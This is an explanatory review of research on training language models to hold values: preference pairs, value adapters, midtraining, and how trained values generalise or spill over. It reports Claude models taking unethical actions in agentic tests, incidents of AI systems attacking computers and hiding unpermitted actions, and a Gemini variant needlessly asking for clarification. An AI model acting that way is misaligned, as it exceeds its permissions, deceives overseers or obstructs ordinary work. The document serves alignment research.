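The trained reward model's judgements changed with the principles it was given. With principles about harmlessness, it agreed with human choices on 71.2 per cent of a harmlessness test and 59.2 per cent of a helpfulness test. With principles about helpfulness, it agreed on 64.1 and 72.1 per cent respectively. Sun and colleagues also tried to fool the model by adding a sentence of self-praise to replies. Its accuracy dropped to 17.3 per cent with the helpfulness principles, but reached 89.8 per cent with a principle, written later, that the AI should not comment on its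 own response.

The reward model was conditioned on principles, but the assistant they trained on its scores with reinforcement learning did not take principles at run time.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of more than 20,000 paired examples in which every context that favours one of two replies is matched by another that favours the other. In one example, the request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favours the essay that uses verified nutritional and historical facts, and the other favours the essay that considers the effect on the food industry. Without the criterion there is no right answer, so a model can score well only by using it. Existing preference models made some, but not full, use of the added context. Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward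 model for the task, and it did better than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

*Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Gallego, 2024) compares one-way and two-way training on the same pairs, each made up of an uncensored reply and a safe rewrite of it. In one-way training, a model learned to prefer the safe reply when instructed to be harmless. In two-way training, another model also learned to prefer the uncensored reply when instructed to be uncensored. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter base model followed the harmless instruction 73 per cent of the time and the uncensored one 85 per cent of the time. One-way training raised the first figure to 96 per cent but reduced the second to 12 per cent, while two-way training raised both to 100 per cent. In a larger model, one-way training reduced compliance with the uncensored instruction from 65 per cent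 to zero.

That zero is a failure for Gallego's goal of letting developers switch safety on and off, but it is what a company would want if its model should always refuse harmful requests. The test also appears to use the same two instructions as the training data, so it doesn't show that the model would follow differently worded ones.

The same swap can also teach degrees of a value. In *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025), a model generated replies meant to score low, moderate or extremely high on a rubric for writing style. Two replies with different target scores gave two training examples, one with an instruction for each score, and the labels for the preferred and rejected replies were swapped to match. Training on just 900 examples raised the share of replies in the requested range from 52–68 per cent to 76–83 per cent across five models.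 This was an easier task than teaching degrees of honesty, because nobody has to accept a style as right or wrong.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, ran the comparison on conflicts between preferences, such as taking risks and avoiding them. The model reads a scene and a preference, then picks the option that fits. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, with the preferences labelled A and B:

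| Training | Accuracy when given A | Accuracy when given B |
|---|---|---|
| None (preference described in the prompt) | 48.3% | 63.5% |
| SFT on A only | 85.3% | 35.3% |
| SFT on B only | 33.7% | 85.6% |
| SFT on both | 85.1% | 74.2% |
| Both, with the two sides of each conflict trained together | 88.3% | 81.8% |

Training on one preference made this model much worse at following the other, as expected from the shortcut argument. But models don't always learn the shortcut. In Llama-3.1-8B, SFT on A alone raised accuracy on A from 48.3 to 94.2 per cent and on B from 55.5 to 64.4 per cent. Training on both still gave a better balance between the two.

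The last row of the table shows Wang and colleagues' own method, which adds the losses for the two opposing examples and minimises the sum. With equal weights, this is the ordinary SFT loss over the same data, with only the examples grouped differently. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are therefore odd. Their method reached 77.5 and 72.4 per cent, while SFT on both directions reached only 52.1 and 67.5, below the untrained model on both preferences. Some other difference in the training settings may be responsible. The case for training on both directions is stronger than the case for combining them this way.

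### The value gap

Swapping labels achieves nothing if both replies express the same value. The *value gap* is how much the two replies in a pair differ in the value they express, rather than in style or length. It is usually small in ordinary preference data.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Value Drifts* while tracing how a model's positions change during training. Their "values" are stances on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate action, and are narrower than Schwartz's. At intervals during training, each model answered 50 questions per topic, five times each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. They averaged these three probabilities for each topic and defined drift as the change in each average between the start and end of a training stage.

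Supervised fine-tuning shifted the models' stances early in training, sometimes by a large amount. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of the training steps. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them a view on immigration.

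The next stage was training on preferences, with three methods:

- PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, first trains a reward model on the pairs. It then trains the language model to get high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point.
- DPO works directly on the pairs, as described above.
- SimPO also works on the pairs, but without a reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) of the two replies, and aims for the chosen one to lead by a fixed margin.

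DPO training on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, changed no stance by more than 0.13 on the three topics reported. Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the data was responsible, so they compared the stances of the chosen and rejected replies. Each reply has three probabilities, for support, neutral and oppose, and the gap between two replies is the distance between their sets of probabilities. Replies at (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9) are √(0.9² + 0² + 0.9²), or 1.27, apart. Two balanced replies at (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) are only 0.14 apart. In both UltraFeedback and a second popular dataset, most pairs had a very small gap. The replies differed mainly in wordiness, tone and style.

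They then built pairs with a wide value gap. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the same two datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer each one twice, once as an assistant that strongly supports the value and once as an assistant that strongly opposes it. They chose this model because it rarely refused. They checked 100 pairs by hand and found that the answers followed the instructions. Because the two answers came from separate requests, these pairs have little context control.

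Each method was run twice, first with the supporting answers as the chosen ones and then with the labels reversed. The table gives the change in the probability of the chosen stance for Llama-3-3B after fine-tuning on WildChat. The averages cover all 11 topics.

| Method | Supporting answers chosen: immigration | Average | Opposing answers chosen: immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
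| DPO | +0.53 | +0.42 | +0.46 | +0.49 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.17 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

With a wide value gap, then, DPO can move a model's stance a long way in either direction. On immigration, the reversed labels mostly turned neutral answers into opposing ones. The probability of a neutral answer fell by 0.40, while that of a supportive answer fell by only 0.06. (The main text of the paper describes the 0.46 as a rise in support, but the full results list it under opposition.)

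Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans towards but only partly moves it towards one it leans against. Their full results support this for Qwen3-4B, where the average change was 0.44 with supporting answers chosen and 0.23 with the labels reversed, but not for Llama-3-3B, which moved slightly further with the reversed labels and shifted by 0.90 towards opposing abortion.

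The ranking of the three methods is also less secure than it looks. Bhatia and colleagues ran DPO at a learning rate 20 times that of the other two, which could explain much of the difference they attribute to the design of each loss, such as PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. PPO also moved the model much further when it started from a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, where the reversed labels raised opposition to immigration by 0.37. The paper prints identical PPO figures for Llama and Qwen in this condition, so at least one set must be a mistake. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 on ordinary UltraFeedback data, about as much as it did on the synthetic pairs. The benefit of a wide value gap is clear only for DPO.

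The effect of β is also unsettled. According to the formula, a larger β should keep the model closer to the reference. A margin of 0.5 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 5 when β = 0.1, but by only 1 when β = 0.5. Bhatia and colleagues describe the same effect for PPO, where β is the strength of the penalty, but report the opposite for DPO, with smaller values producing less drift. A developer would do better to try several values than to rely on either account.

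Each of these runs trains a model to take one stance. The training prompts don't name the value, so the supporting and opposing versions are two separate models. Combining the two sets of labels without naming the value would give one model contradictory targets. If each prompt named the value, the same 9,453 pairs would train a single model in both directions.

### One adapter per value

Another way to condition a model on a value is to train a separate component for each value and choose among them at run time. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, by Rashon Poole and Farnaz Jahanbakhsh, does this for the 19 refined Schwartz values using LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Each adapter serves only one value, so it can learn from one direction of each pair.

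Poole and Jahanbakhsh built their data from 132 pairs of values, with the two values in each pair drawn from different regions of the Schwartz circle. For each pair, GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini wrote about 12 first-person stories that end in an open request for advice, along with a short reply supporting each value. In one story, the narrator has won a six-month residency to document street vendors, but also delivers medicine to older neighbours and helps a sister with newborn twins.

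Three judge models (GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini) checked that each story called for advice, that the two sides conflicted, and that they were equally defensible and fairly worded. The judges also named one main value and up to four secondary values for each reply. Poole and Jahanbakhsh discarded a story if either reply's main value didn't match the one intended, and settled the other labels by majority vote. This left 1,501 scenarios. All the writers and judges were OpenAI models, so the three votes are a less independent check than votes from three unrelated models would be.

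To train the adapter for a value, they selected scenarios where exactly one of the two replies strongly expressed that value. One scenario could supply pairs for several values, because a reply about the residency may express achievement as well as self-direction. They trained each adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, using about 137 pairs per value.

The first attempt produced poor advice because the replies in the pairs were short, and the trained model's answers became too brief to discuss the trade-offs in the story. Matching the two sides for length would not have helped, since a model can also learn a length that both sides share. The remedy was to have GPT-4o expand every reply into full advice while preserving the contrast, and to train on those versions instead. The replies in the pairs should therefore resemble the output the developer wants.

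At run time, a judge model scores each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this score by the value's importance to the user, measured relative to the user's own average, and selects the two values with the highest products. Suppose a user scores 1.4 on wealth, 1.2 on achievement, 1.0 on independence and 0.1 on caring. If wealth is only partly relevant to the residency and the other three are fully relevant, the products are 0.7, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.1. The system therefore applies the adapters for achievement and independence, although the user cares most about wealth.

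The user profiles came from a questionnaire completed by 959 Americans. Poole and Jahanbakhsh selected 152 profiles, eight for each dominant value, to be as different as possible. They combined each profile with 132 scenarios held back from training. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly every reply expressed each value. The main measure is the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's priorities, counting only relevant values. A correlation of 1 means the orders match exactly. With four relevant values, a reply that swapped the user's first and second priorities, and also the third and fourth, would score 0.6.

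The unmodified model's correlation was 0.131, and telling it the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity barely changed this (0.133). The adapters raised the correlation to 0.377, and adding a targeted prompt, which names the two selected values, raised it to 0.522. For a user who cares most about achievement, independence and wealth, the unmodified model recommended turning down the residency to stay with the family and neighbours, but with the adapters it recommended going.

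### How much of this do people notice?

Stronger personalisation came with lower ratings for reasoning. GPT-4o, the judge model, rated how well each reply's reasons supported its recommendation on a scale of 1 to 5. Its average rating was 4.00 for the unmodified model and 3.41 for the adapters with the targeted prompt. When 52 people rated a sample of the same replies, the drop was smaller, from 4.10 to 3.88. GPT-4o may therefore have marked some replies down for their values, even though its instructions were to disregard them. But two people rating the same reply agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a weighted kappa of 0.10), so the human ratings don't show reliably how much the reasoning suffered.

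A second study, with 51 people, tested whether readers could see the intended values in replies from the unmodified model and from the model with the targeted prompt alone. The prompt raised ratings of the targeted values only slightly, from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale, and hardly changed those of other values. By the judge model's ratings, the same prompt had nearly tripled the rank correlation, from 0.131 to 0.372. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not ask people to rate the values in replies from the adapters, so the figure of 0.522 depends on a judge model whose ratings correlated at 0.48 with human ones.

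Results were weakest for people who put self-enhancement first. The adapters with the targeted prompt reached a correlation of 0.41 among users whose top value was dominance, compared with 0.61 among those who put the preservation of nature first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that ambitious or status-seeking advice goes against the model's cautious, prosocial defaults. The unmodified model's scores fit this explanation: −0.04 for the dominance group and 0.24 for the nature group. With training, the correlation rose more for the dominance group (by 0.45, against 0.37), but it ended lower because it started lower.

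### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Poole and Jahanbakhsh also computed steering vectors from the original short pairs and repeated the whole comparison on Qwen3-8B. In the table, "match" is the rank correlation with the user's priorities and "logic" is the judge model's score out of 5.

| Method | Llama match | Llama logic | Qwen match | Qwen logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.131 | 4.00 | 0.096 | 4.07 |
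| Prompt with all 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 | 0.399 | 2.90 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 | 0.541 | 3.49 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 3.46 | 0.343 | 3.24 |
| Adapters | 0.377 | 3.70 | 0.249 | 3.98 |
| Steering and targeted prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 | 0.543 | 2.74 |
| Adapters and targeted prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 | 0.593 | 3.30 |

The targeted prompt did better than the full profile in both models, and also in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.354 against 0.214). Poole and Jahanbakhsh credit the choice of relevant values and a clause in the prompt that lists up to two values the user considers unimportant. The clause seems to matter most, since without it the correlation in Llama dropped from 0.363 to 0.295 on a smaller set of replies, about the same as with the full profile. It helps to tell a model which values matter less as well as which matter more, much as it helps to train on both sides of a pair.

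Training adds less when the model already follows the prompt well. In Llama, the adapters and the targeted prompt were about equally effective, and combining them gave a large improvement. In Qwen, the prompt alone was more than twice as effective as the adapters alone, and adding the adapters to the prompt raised the correlation by only 0.05. Both models are small by current standards, so a developer working with a stronger one should measure what a good prompt achieves before writing any pairs.

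Steering has the weakest support of these methods. In Qwen, adding it to the targeted prompt had almost no further benefit and lowered the logic score by 0.75 points, although Poole and Jahanbakhsh tuned it less carefully for that model than for Llama. In ConVA's user study, steering did far better than prompting, but the prompt said only that the model had a high level of the value. In VIAS, too, steering vectors worked best alongside a prompt that named the relevant values.

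The methods also differ in what they require to add a new value. A targeted prompt needs only a definition. A steering vector or an adapter needs a new set of pairs, and an adapter also needs a training run. Anyone who applies two adapters or two vectors at once also assumes that their effects add up. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that values in tension, the ones for which people most need advice, could partly cancel each other.

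Prompts and removable adapters are poor substitutes for training the model itself when a value is meant to be permanent, because whoever controls the system can rewrite a prompt or unload an adapter. If honesty is supposed to survive both changes, it has to be in the model's own weights, and the training pairs should not include examples that treat a lie as the correct answer when the model is instructed to be dishonest.

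## Whether trained values carry over to new situations

Developers usually test a newly trained value on examples held back from the training set. If the same prompts generated the training and test examples, a good score shows only that the model can handle similar examples. Users will bring situations the training pairs don't cover. For example, a model that learned honesty by giving advice may later have to be honest while managing someone's email.

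### Three distances from the training data

A trained model is *consistent* at a given distance from its training data if it upholds the value there about as reliably as on examples like those in the data. For example, the value might be honesty, and in every training pair an employee might ask for advice about an error in a report that a client already has.

| Distance | Example | What a learned value would do and a learned pattern wouldn't |
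|---|---|---|
| New wording | The same question as a rushed text message that never uses the word "mistake" | Give the same advice, but change it if the only error is a misplaced comma |
| New situation of the same kind | A user wants help with a reference for a former colleague who was often late | Find the honest course when there is no error to own up to |
| Different role or format | The model, working as an agent, finds that it sent a client the wrong figures itself | Tell the client, although nobody asked and the admission delays its task |

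Evaluators need to compare the trained model with the untrained one at each distance from the training scenarios, because the untrained model may already do the right thing. Distance is also an inexact measure of difficulty, since a model could fail an oddly phrased question close to its training and still pass an easy test further away, in which it acts as an agent.

### From survey answers to conduct

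Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tested the same trained models from the first distance to the third. They wrote 594 short descriptions of the ten Schwartz values and put them into survey templates, which gave 16,000 questions asking for a rating from 1 to 6. To train a model away from one value, they changed all its ratings for that value to 1, kept its original ratings for the other nine, and ran SFT on the edited set. They did this separately for each value in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

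On descriptions the models hadn't seen, ratings of the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings of the other values changed by only 0.2 to 0.6. These descriptions used the same templates as the training data, so the models had learned to recognise the value in new sentences, but there is little evidence here that the training carries over beyond those templates.

The next test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. One author, only recently out of debt, had refused a friend a large loan. Someone who values security would side with the author, so a model trained away from security should be readier to blame the author. GPT-4o labelled each post with a value and the verdicts to expect, and two people who checked 290 of the labels found them mostly reasonable. The score for each post is

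gain = Δp(expected verdict) − Δp(opposite verdict) + ½ Δp(remaining verdict)

where Δp is the change in a verdict's probability compared with a model trained on unaltered ratings. The average gain was 5.1 per cent for Falcon3, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 and 18.5 for Qwen3. These are smaller shifts than they look, because a verdict that loses probability to its opposite counts twice. Moving 5.3 percentage points from one to the other would be enough for Llama's score.

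Five values, including security and benevolence, shifted verdicts the expected way in all three models. Conformity did not in any of them, although its survey ratings had dropped. Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording of the descriptions was responsible. Three-quarters of the conformity descriptions contained words such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", and only a fifth contained words for active behaviour, such as "choose" or "support". When GPT-4o rewrote them to describe things a person does, the average gain for conformity rose from about −3 to between 2 and 4. Rewriting the descriptions of three other values to emphasise restraint weakened all three values, and in Qwen3 the gain for universalism fell from 14.6 to −11.8. This gives paired scenarios an advantage if they show people acting on a value.

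Judging someone else's behaviour is closer to giving advice than to acting, so the researchers also used text adventure games in which the model chooses its own moves and collects points. All three models trained away from achievement scored lower in the games, but training away from power had mixed effects. The survey had described power mainly as legitimate influence, wealth and reputation, whereas the games record power-seeking and harm. The value carried over where the new task rewarded what the survey had described.

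### Training on advice, testing on action

Some of the best evidence on the third distance comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. Its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests where the model acts as an agent with a strong goal and comes across an unethical way to pursue it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of fixing this in Claude Sonnet 4, using the average of three such tests.

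| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with the right action and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people in ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 transcripts removed less than a third of the misbehaviour (second row), which is surprising because every transcript showed the assistant turning down an unethical option much like those in the tests.

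To get the responses in the third row, Kutasov and colleagues added a paragraph to the system prompt while the generating model wrote, and removed it before training. The paragraph described an assistant that opposes deception, admits uncertainty and leaves final decisions to people. The responses made the same choice as before but spent more effort on the ethics of it. In one, the assistant works through its obligations before deciding to report an unfair performance measure openly instead of altering the records. (This is reasoning that the user can see. The model's private reasoning was switched off in all of these datasets.)

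In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round some form of oversight. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be allowed to disrupt without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, explains why that decision belongs with the people who run the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approvals. The assistant only gives advice in these conversations, but training on them improved its own actions as much as training on 28 times as many tokens of scenarios similar to the test.

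The result depended largely on the last step of the pipeline, in which Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the reply to fit. Without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, barely better than with no training, so advice on its own doesn't explain the result. The quality of the reply mattered far more than the choice of scenario. It is less certain that the *reasons* in the reply mattered most, because the better replies also differed in tone and in what they recommended. Deleting only the explanation from each reply would test this directly.

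Training on near-test scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's broader automated audit, which covers many kinds of misconduct. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was also trained on near-test scenarios. It almost stopped failing one of the tests, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did, as would be expected if it had learned a pattern from those scenarios. Such training also makes the test less useful, because the developer can no longer infer much from a low score about behaviour in other situations.

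However, the advice data was written with some knowledge of the tests. The pipeline derived its scenarios from a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, which was a willingness to take extreme action for the model's own ends. The training and test scenarios therefore had similar themes, even though the model's role in them was completely different.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026. It trained the model on single replies to people with difficult problems, then tested it in long conversations with a hostile partner and in tasks that required tools. The model's scores improved on all four tests, some only mildly. The team also saw a value carry over too far. After training on examples of asking for clarification of vague requests, an early version also asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" Each example was sensible,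 but the set contained too few cases where a plain answer was right.

### Teaching the reasons first

If explanations help, a developer could teach them before training the model on any examples. *Midtraining* is a stage between a model's initial training and its chat training, in which it is trained on more documents, such as articles and reports. In Model Spec Midtraining (2026), Chloe Li and colleagues used this stage to train a model on documents that explain what a model specification requires and why. They found that these documents affect how the model generalises from the examples that follow.

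Explaining the assistant's reasons to a model before training it on examples can work because most examples fit more than one motive. An assistant that always recommends telling clients the truth might value honesty or might be worried about lawsuits. A model that has already read why the assistant does this is more likely to be honest in situations the examples don't cover.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter with fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on as many tokens about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which the two motives lead to the same choice. When the motives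 later led to different choices, the first copy followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time.

Replacing just 2 per cent of the examples (164) with ones that favoured the rival motive cut charter-following from 90 to 13 per cent in the first copy and profit-seeking from 92 to 46 per cent in the second. The first copy still endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before, so the training had opened a gap between its stated values and its actions.

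A few mislabelled pairs that get through a filter should have less effect than the 164 examples did in the charter experiment. There, the other 98 per cent of examples did not show which motive was right, so only the 164 could determine which one the model learned. In a set of honesty pairs, the correctly labelled pairs would outweigh the mislabelled ones. When most examples fit several motives, the small part of the data that distinguishes between them determines which one the model learns, so a developer should include plenty of examples that do.

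Baines and colleagues also checked whether midtraining teaches rules that the examples never demonstrate. The examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining on documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. In a second setting, an invented version of Python, compliance with undemonstrated rules fell while the models trained on examples of the other rules.

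The choice of rules may make midtraining look worse than it is. The charter includes tie-breakers, such as preferring the crew with fewer runs this year, that nobody could work out from the other clauses. Honesty about invoices, by contrast, follows from the reasons for honesty about reports. The researchers also ran most conditions only once.

Constitutional Midtraining, by Desiree Cho and colleagues (2026), applies the same idea to a constitution. According to Baines and colleagues, it produced gains in several settings, but the gains were weaker where the fine-tuned model had to resist active pressure or deal with a conflict. Results were more encouraging in Anthropic's own experiments, where documents about Claude's constitution, mixed with stories of AIs behaving well, reduced misbehaviour on one of the agent tests from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement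 learning. Reinforcement learning largely removed the benefit in the charter setting, where the documents raised charter-following by 34 per cent when followed by SFT, but by only 8 per cent when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

### Whether the value lasts

A value also has to persist through later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose compassion for animals because ordinary alignment training hardly addresses it, which makes any change easier to attribute to their training. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports in which attention to animal welfare leads to good results, and another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Their test has 26 questions about new situations, some involving fictional species.

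| Stage | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after training | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| After 2,500 unrelated chat examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| After 5,000 unrelated chat examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents supplied about 27 times as many training tokens, so the first row doesn't show that they are the better format. The decline down the middle column is more informative. Training on unrelated examples lowered the document-trained model's score by about a third. The other model improved without any more training data about animals, so the test must partly measure skill at answering questions.

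In a separate comparison, before the compassion faded, a model trained on the animal documents, which never mention humans, also showed more compassion for people than a model trained on documents about urban density. The compassion had therefore carried over to a new kind of situation, though the test of human compassion had only 15 questions and nobody had checked the main test's judge model against expert ratings.

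In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) introduced values from the start of training. They used a model to insert a short comment into about a tenth of the documents in the training corpus. In each comment, an assistant reflects in the first person on the text and on a written constitution. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. The comments appeared throughout one model's training, while the same comments appeared only in the final stage of another's. All the models then had the same chat training.

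On two-option dilemmas that the training had never targeted, the model trained with comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one with late comments. Late comments were no better than none. With a smaller model and a fifth of the data, the advantage of starting early was only about 4 points, so small experiments may understate it. Further training on chemistry weakened the values in every model, but mixing in 5 per cent of the earlier safety examples restored them, a remedy that Brazilek and Tidmarsh could also have used.

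These results cover only the first two distances. The researchers inferred each choice from the probabilities the model gave to the two options, because models this small often hedge when they write freely. Nobody tested the models as agents. The models' choices in the dilemmas reflected the values only if the chat training used responses written in the same voice as the comments. Few developers can afford to retrain a model from scratch each time they want to add a value.

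### The case for optimism and Lindsey's doubts

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that good explanations and varied data make alignment training generalise. Variety helped even when it looked irrelevant. The model's scores on the agent tests improved faster when its chat-based reinforcement learning included tools it never needed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), from the same company, also offers support. In that study, AI agents designed training methods to counter ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

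Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computers or tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every model it has released since Opus 4.5, so those methods have not been enough to prevent these problems.

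The two views conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues found one dataset whose effects carried over well to new situations, after trying many whose effects didn't, including a version of the same advice data that had almost no effect. Since most of these attempts failed, Lindsey's view is the better guide to what a new set of paired scenarios will do, at least until its developer has tested the trained model in a different role.

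### Does the opposing side help?

Most of this evidence comes from scenarios or documents that don't pair a better response with a worse one. Anthropic's transcripts show only good responses, and the animal documents, the comments in Synthetic Persona Pretraining and the survey ratings don't contrast two responses either. This evidence bears on whether reasons, variety and timing help a value carry over, but it can't show whether adding a worse response to each scenario would help more.

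Google DeepMind came closest to testing that. For each question in its advice data, it also generated a rejected reply from a model that wasn't instructed to show the trait, and checked that the reply didn't show it anyway. Ordinary DPO mostly made the rejected replies less likely instead of making the good ones more likely, which its loss allows, so the team switched to a bounded version. The results were sometimes marginally better than with SFT on the good replies alone, but the team decided that the gain wasn't worth the extra work. The rejected replies lacked the trait but didn't violate it. Because Gemini is fairly well behaved by default, the good and rejected replies probably differed little in the values they showed, and pairs that differ more might do better.

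Nie and colleagues also trained models with DPO on pairs of sentences, one affirming a value and the other opposing it. Average gains on the Reddit posts ranged from −3.6 to 1.1 per cent, compared with 5.1 to 18.5 per cent for SFT on ratings. But DPO taught the models to prefer certain sentences, while SFT taught them to give certain numbers, so the use of opposing sentences was only one of several differences between the methods.

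OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compares a model about the size of o4-mini, trained on 230,000 documents in which a fictional AI behaves well, with another trained on as many in which it behaves badly. Both then received the same reasoning training. The first model gave better answers to multiple-choice questions close to the documents, as expected. The two scored about the same on most conversational tests, though the model trained on bad behaviour did better on one, and they did not differ significantly on average on agentic tasks. Both matched or beat a model trained on neither set on every conversational test, so exposure to these dilemmas may matter more than whether the AI behaves well in them. However, neither model was trained on both kinds of document together or taught which behaviour was preferable.

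To isolate the effect of the opposing replies, a developer could run DPO twice on the same scenes and supporting replies. The rejected replies would violate the value in one run, and in the other they would respect it but be equally bad in some unrelated way, such as poor organisation. Any difference between the two models at the third distance would come from the contrast in values. None of these studies made that comparison.

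## What training on one value does to the others

Training on one value that generalizes to new situations can also change a model's other values. A developer who trains a model to be honest may find that it has also become blunter, less loyal to colleagues or quicker to refuse requests, even though no label in the training data covered these traits.

### Why one value rarely moves alone

Training on one value affects others partly because it rewards everything a reply expresses, and few scenarios involve only one value. In the dilemma over a colleague's error, telling the client today is more honest and less loyal than waiting until Monday. It also protects the client's money and may break a company rule about who contacts clients.

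The other part of the explanation is how the model itself represents values. When Mittal and colleagues computed vectors for 21 workplace values, the first versions nearly all pointed the same way, from breaking rules towards following them. If a model's representations of values overlap like this, training on one value will shift the others too.

### Forty-nine values, trained one at a time

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured this spillover for dozens of values in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They started with 211 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and kept 66 that a single reply can clearly follow or break. These are much narrower than Schwartz's values, and include giving honest feedback on creative work when the user hopes for praise and answering without unsolicited moralising.

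They used four base models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from Qwen3, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each value they trained a separate copy of each model, in two ways:

- **DPO:** 4,000 pairs per value from six existing preference datasets. A judge model estimated how likely someone committed to the value would be to prefer each response, and a pair qualified only if the two probabilities differed by at least 0.5. Only 49 of the values had enough pairs.
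- **SFT:** 5,000 synthetic examples per value, written by a generating model under instructions to put that value above everything else.

The tests used 11,188 scenarios generated with ConflictScope, the pipeline that stages value conflicts in conversation. Each scenario set two of the 66 values against each other, and a judge model scored how far the replies favoured each one. A value's adherence score, from 0 to 1, was its average over all the scenarios that involved it.

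The *generalization score* G describes what training on one value does to another. If the second value's adherence score is *a* before training and *a′* afterwards, then

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) when the score rises

G = (a′ − a) / a when the score falls

G is therefore the share of the possible rise, or of the possible fall, that training produced. Suppose a developer trains a model to give honest creative feedback and wants to know whether it has become more preachy. Before training, its score for avoiding a preachy tone is 0.60. If the score rises to 0.70, G is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. If it falls to 0.45, G is −0.15/0.60, or −0.25. (An earlier version of the score divided by 1 − a in both cases, so a value that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would have scored −6. Here it scores −0.32.)

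Training on a value raised the model's adherence to it by an average of 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the model and method. In Qwen3-8B with DPO, the average increase was 0.33, while each of the other values changed by an average of 0.18 in either direction, more than half as much. In the worst case, training on one value removed nearly four-fifths of the model's adherence to another (G = −0.79).

The pattern of spillover was similar in all four models. Correlations between models trained with the same method ranged from 0.87 to 0.94, and those between DPO and SFT from 0.58 to 0.69. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that different models organise values similarly. Shared training data could also explain it, because models trained with the same method learned each value from the same examples. If the honest replies in those 4,000 pairs also tended to be blunt, all four models would have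 become blunter. The weaker agreement between methods, which used different data, fits this explanation.

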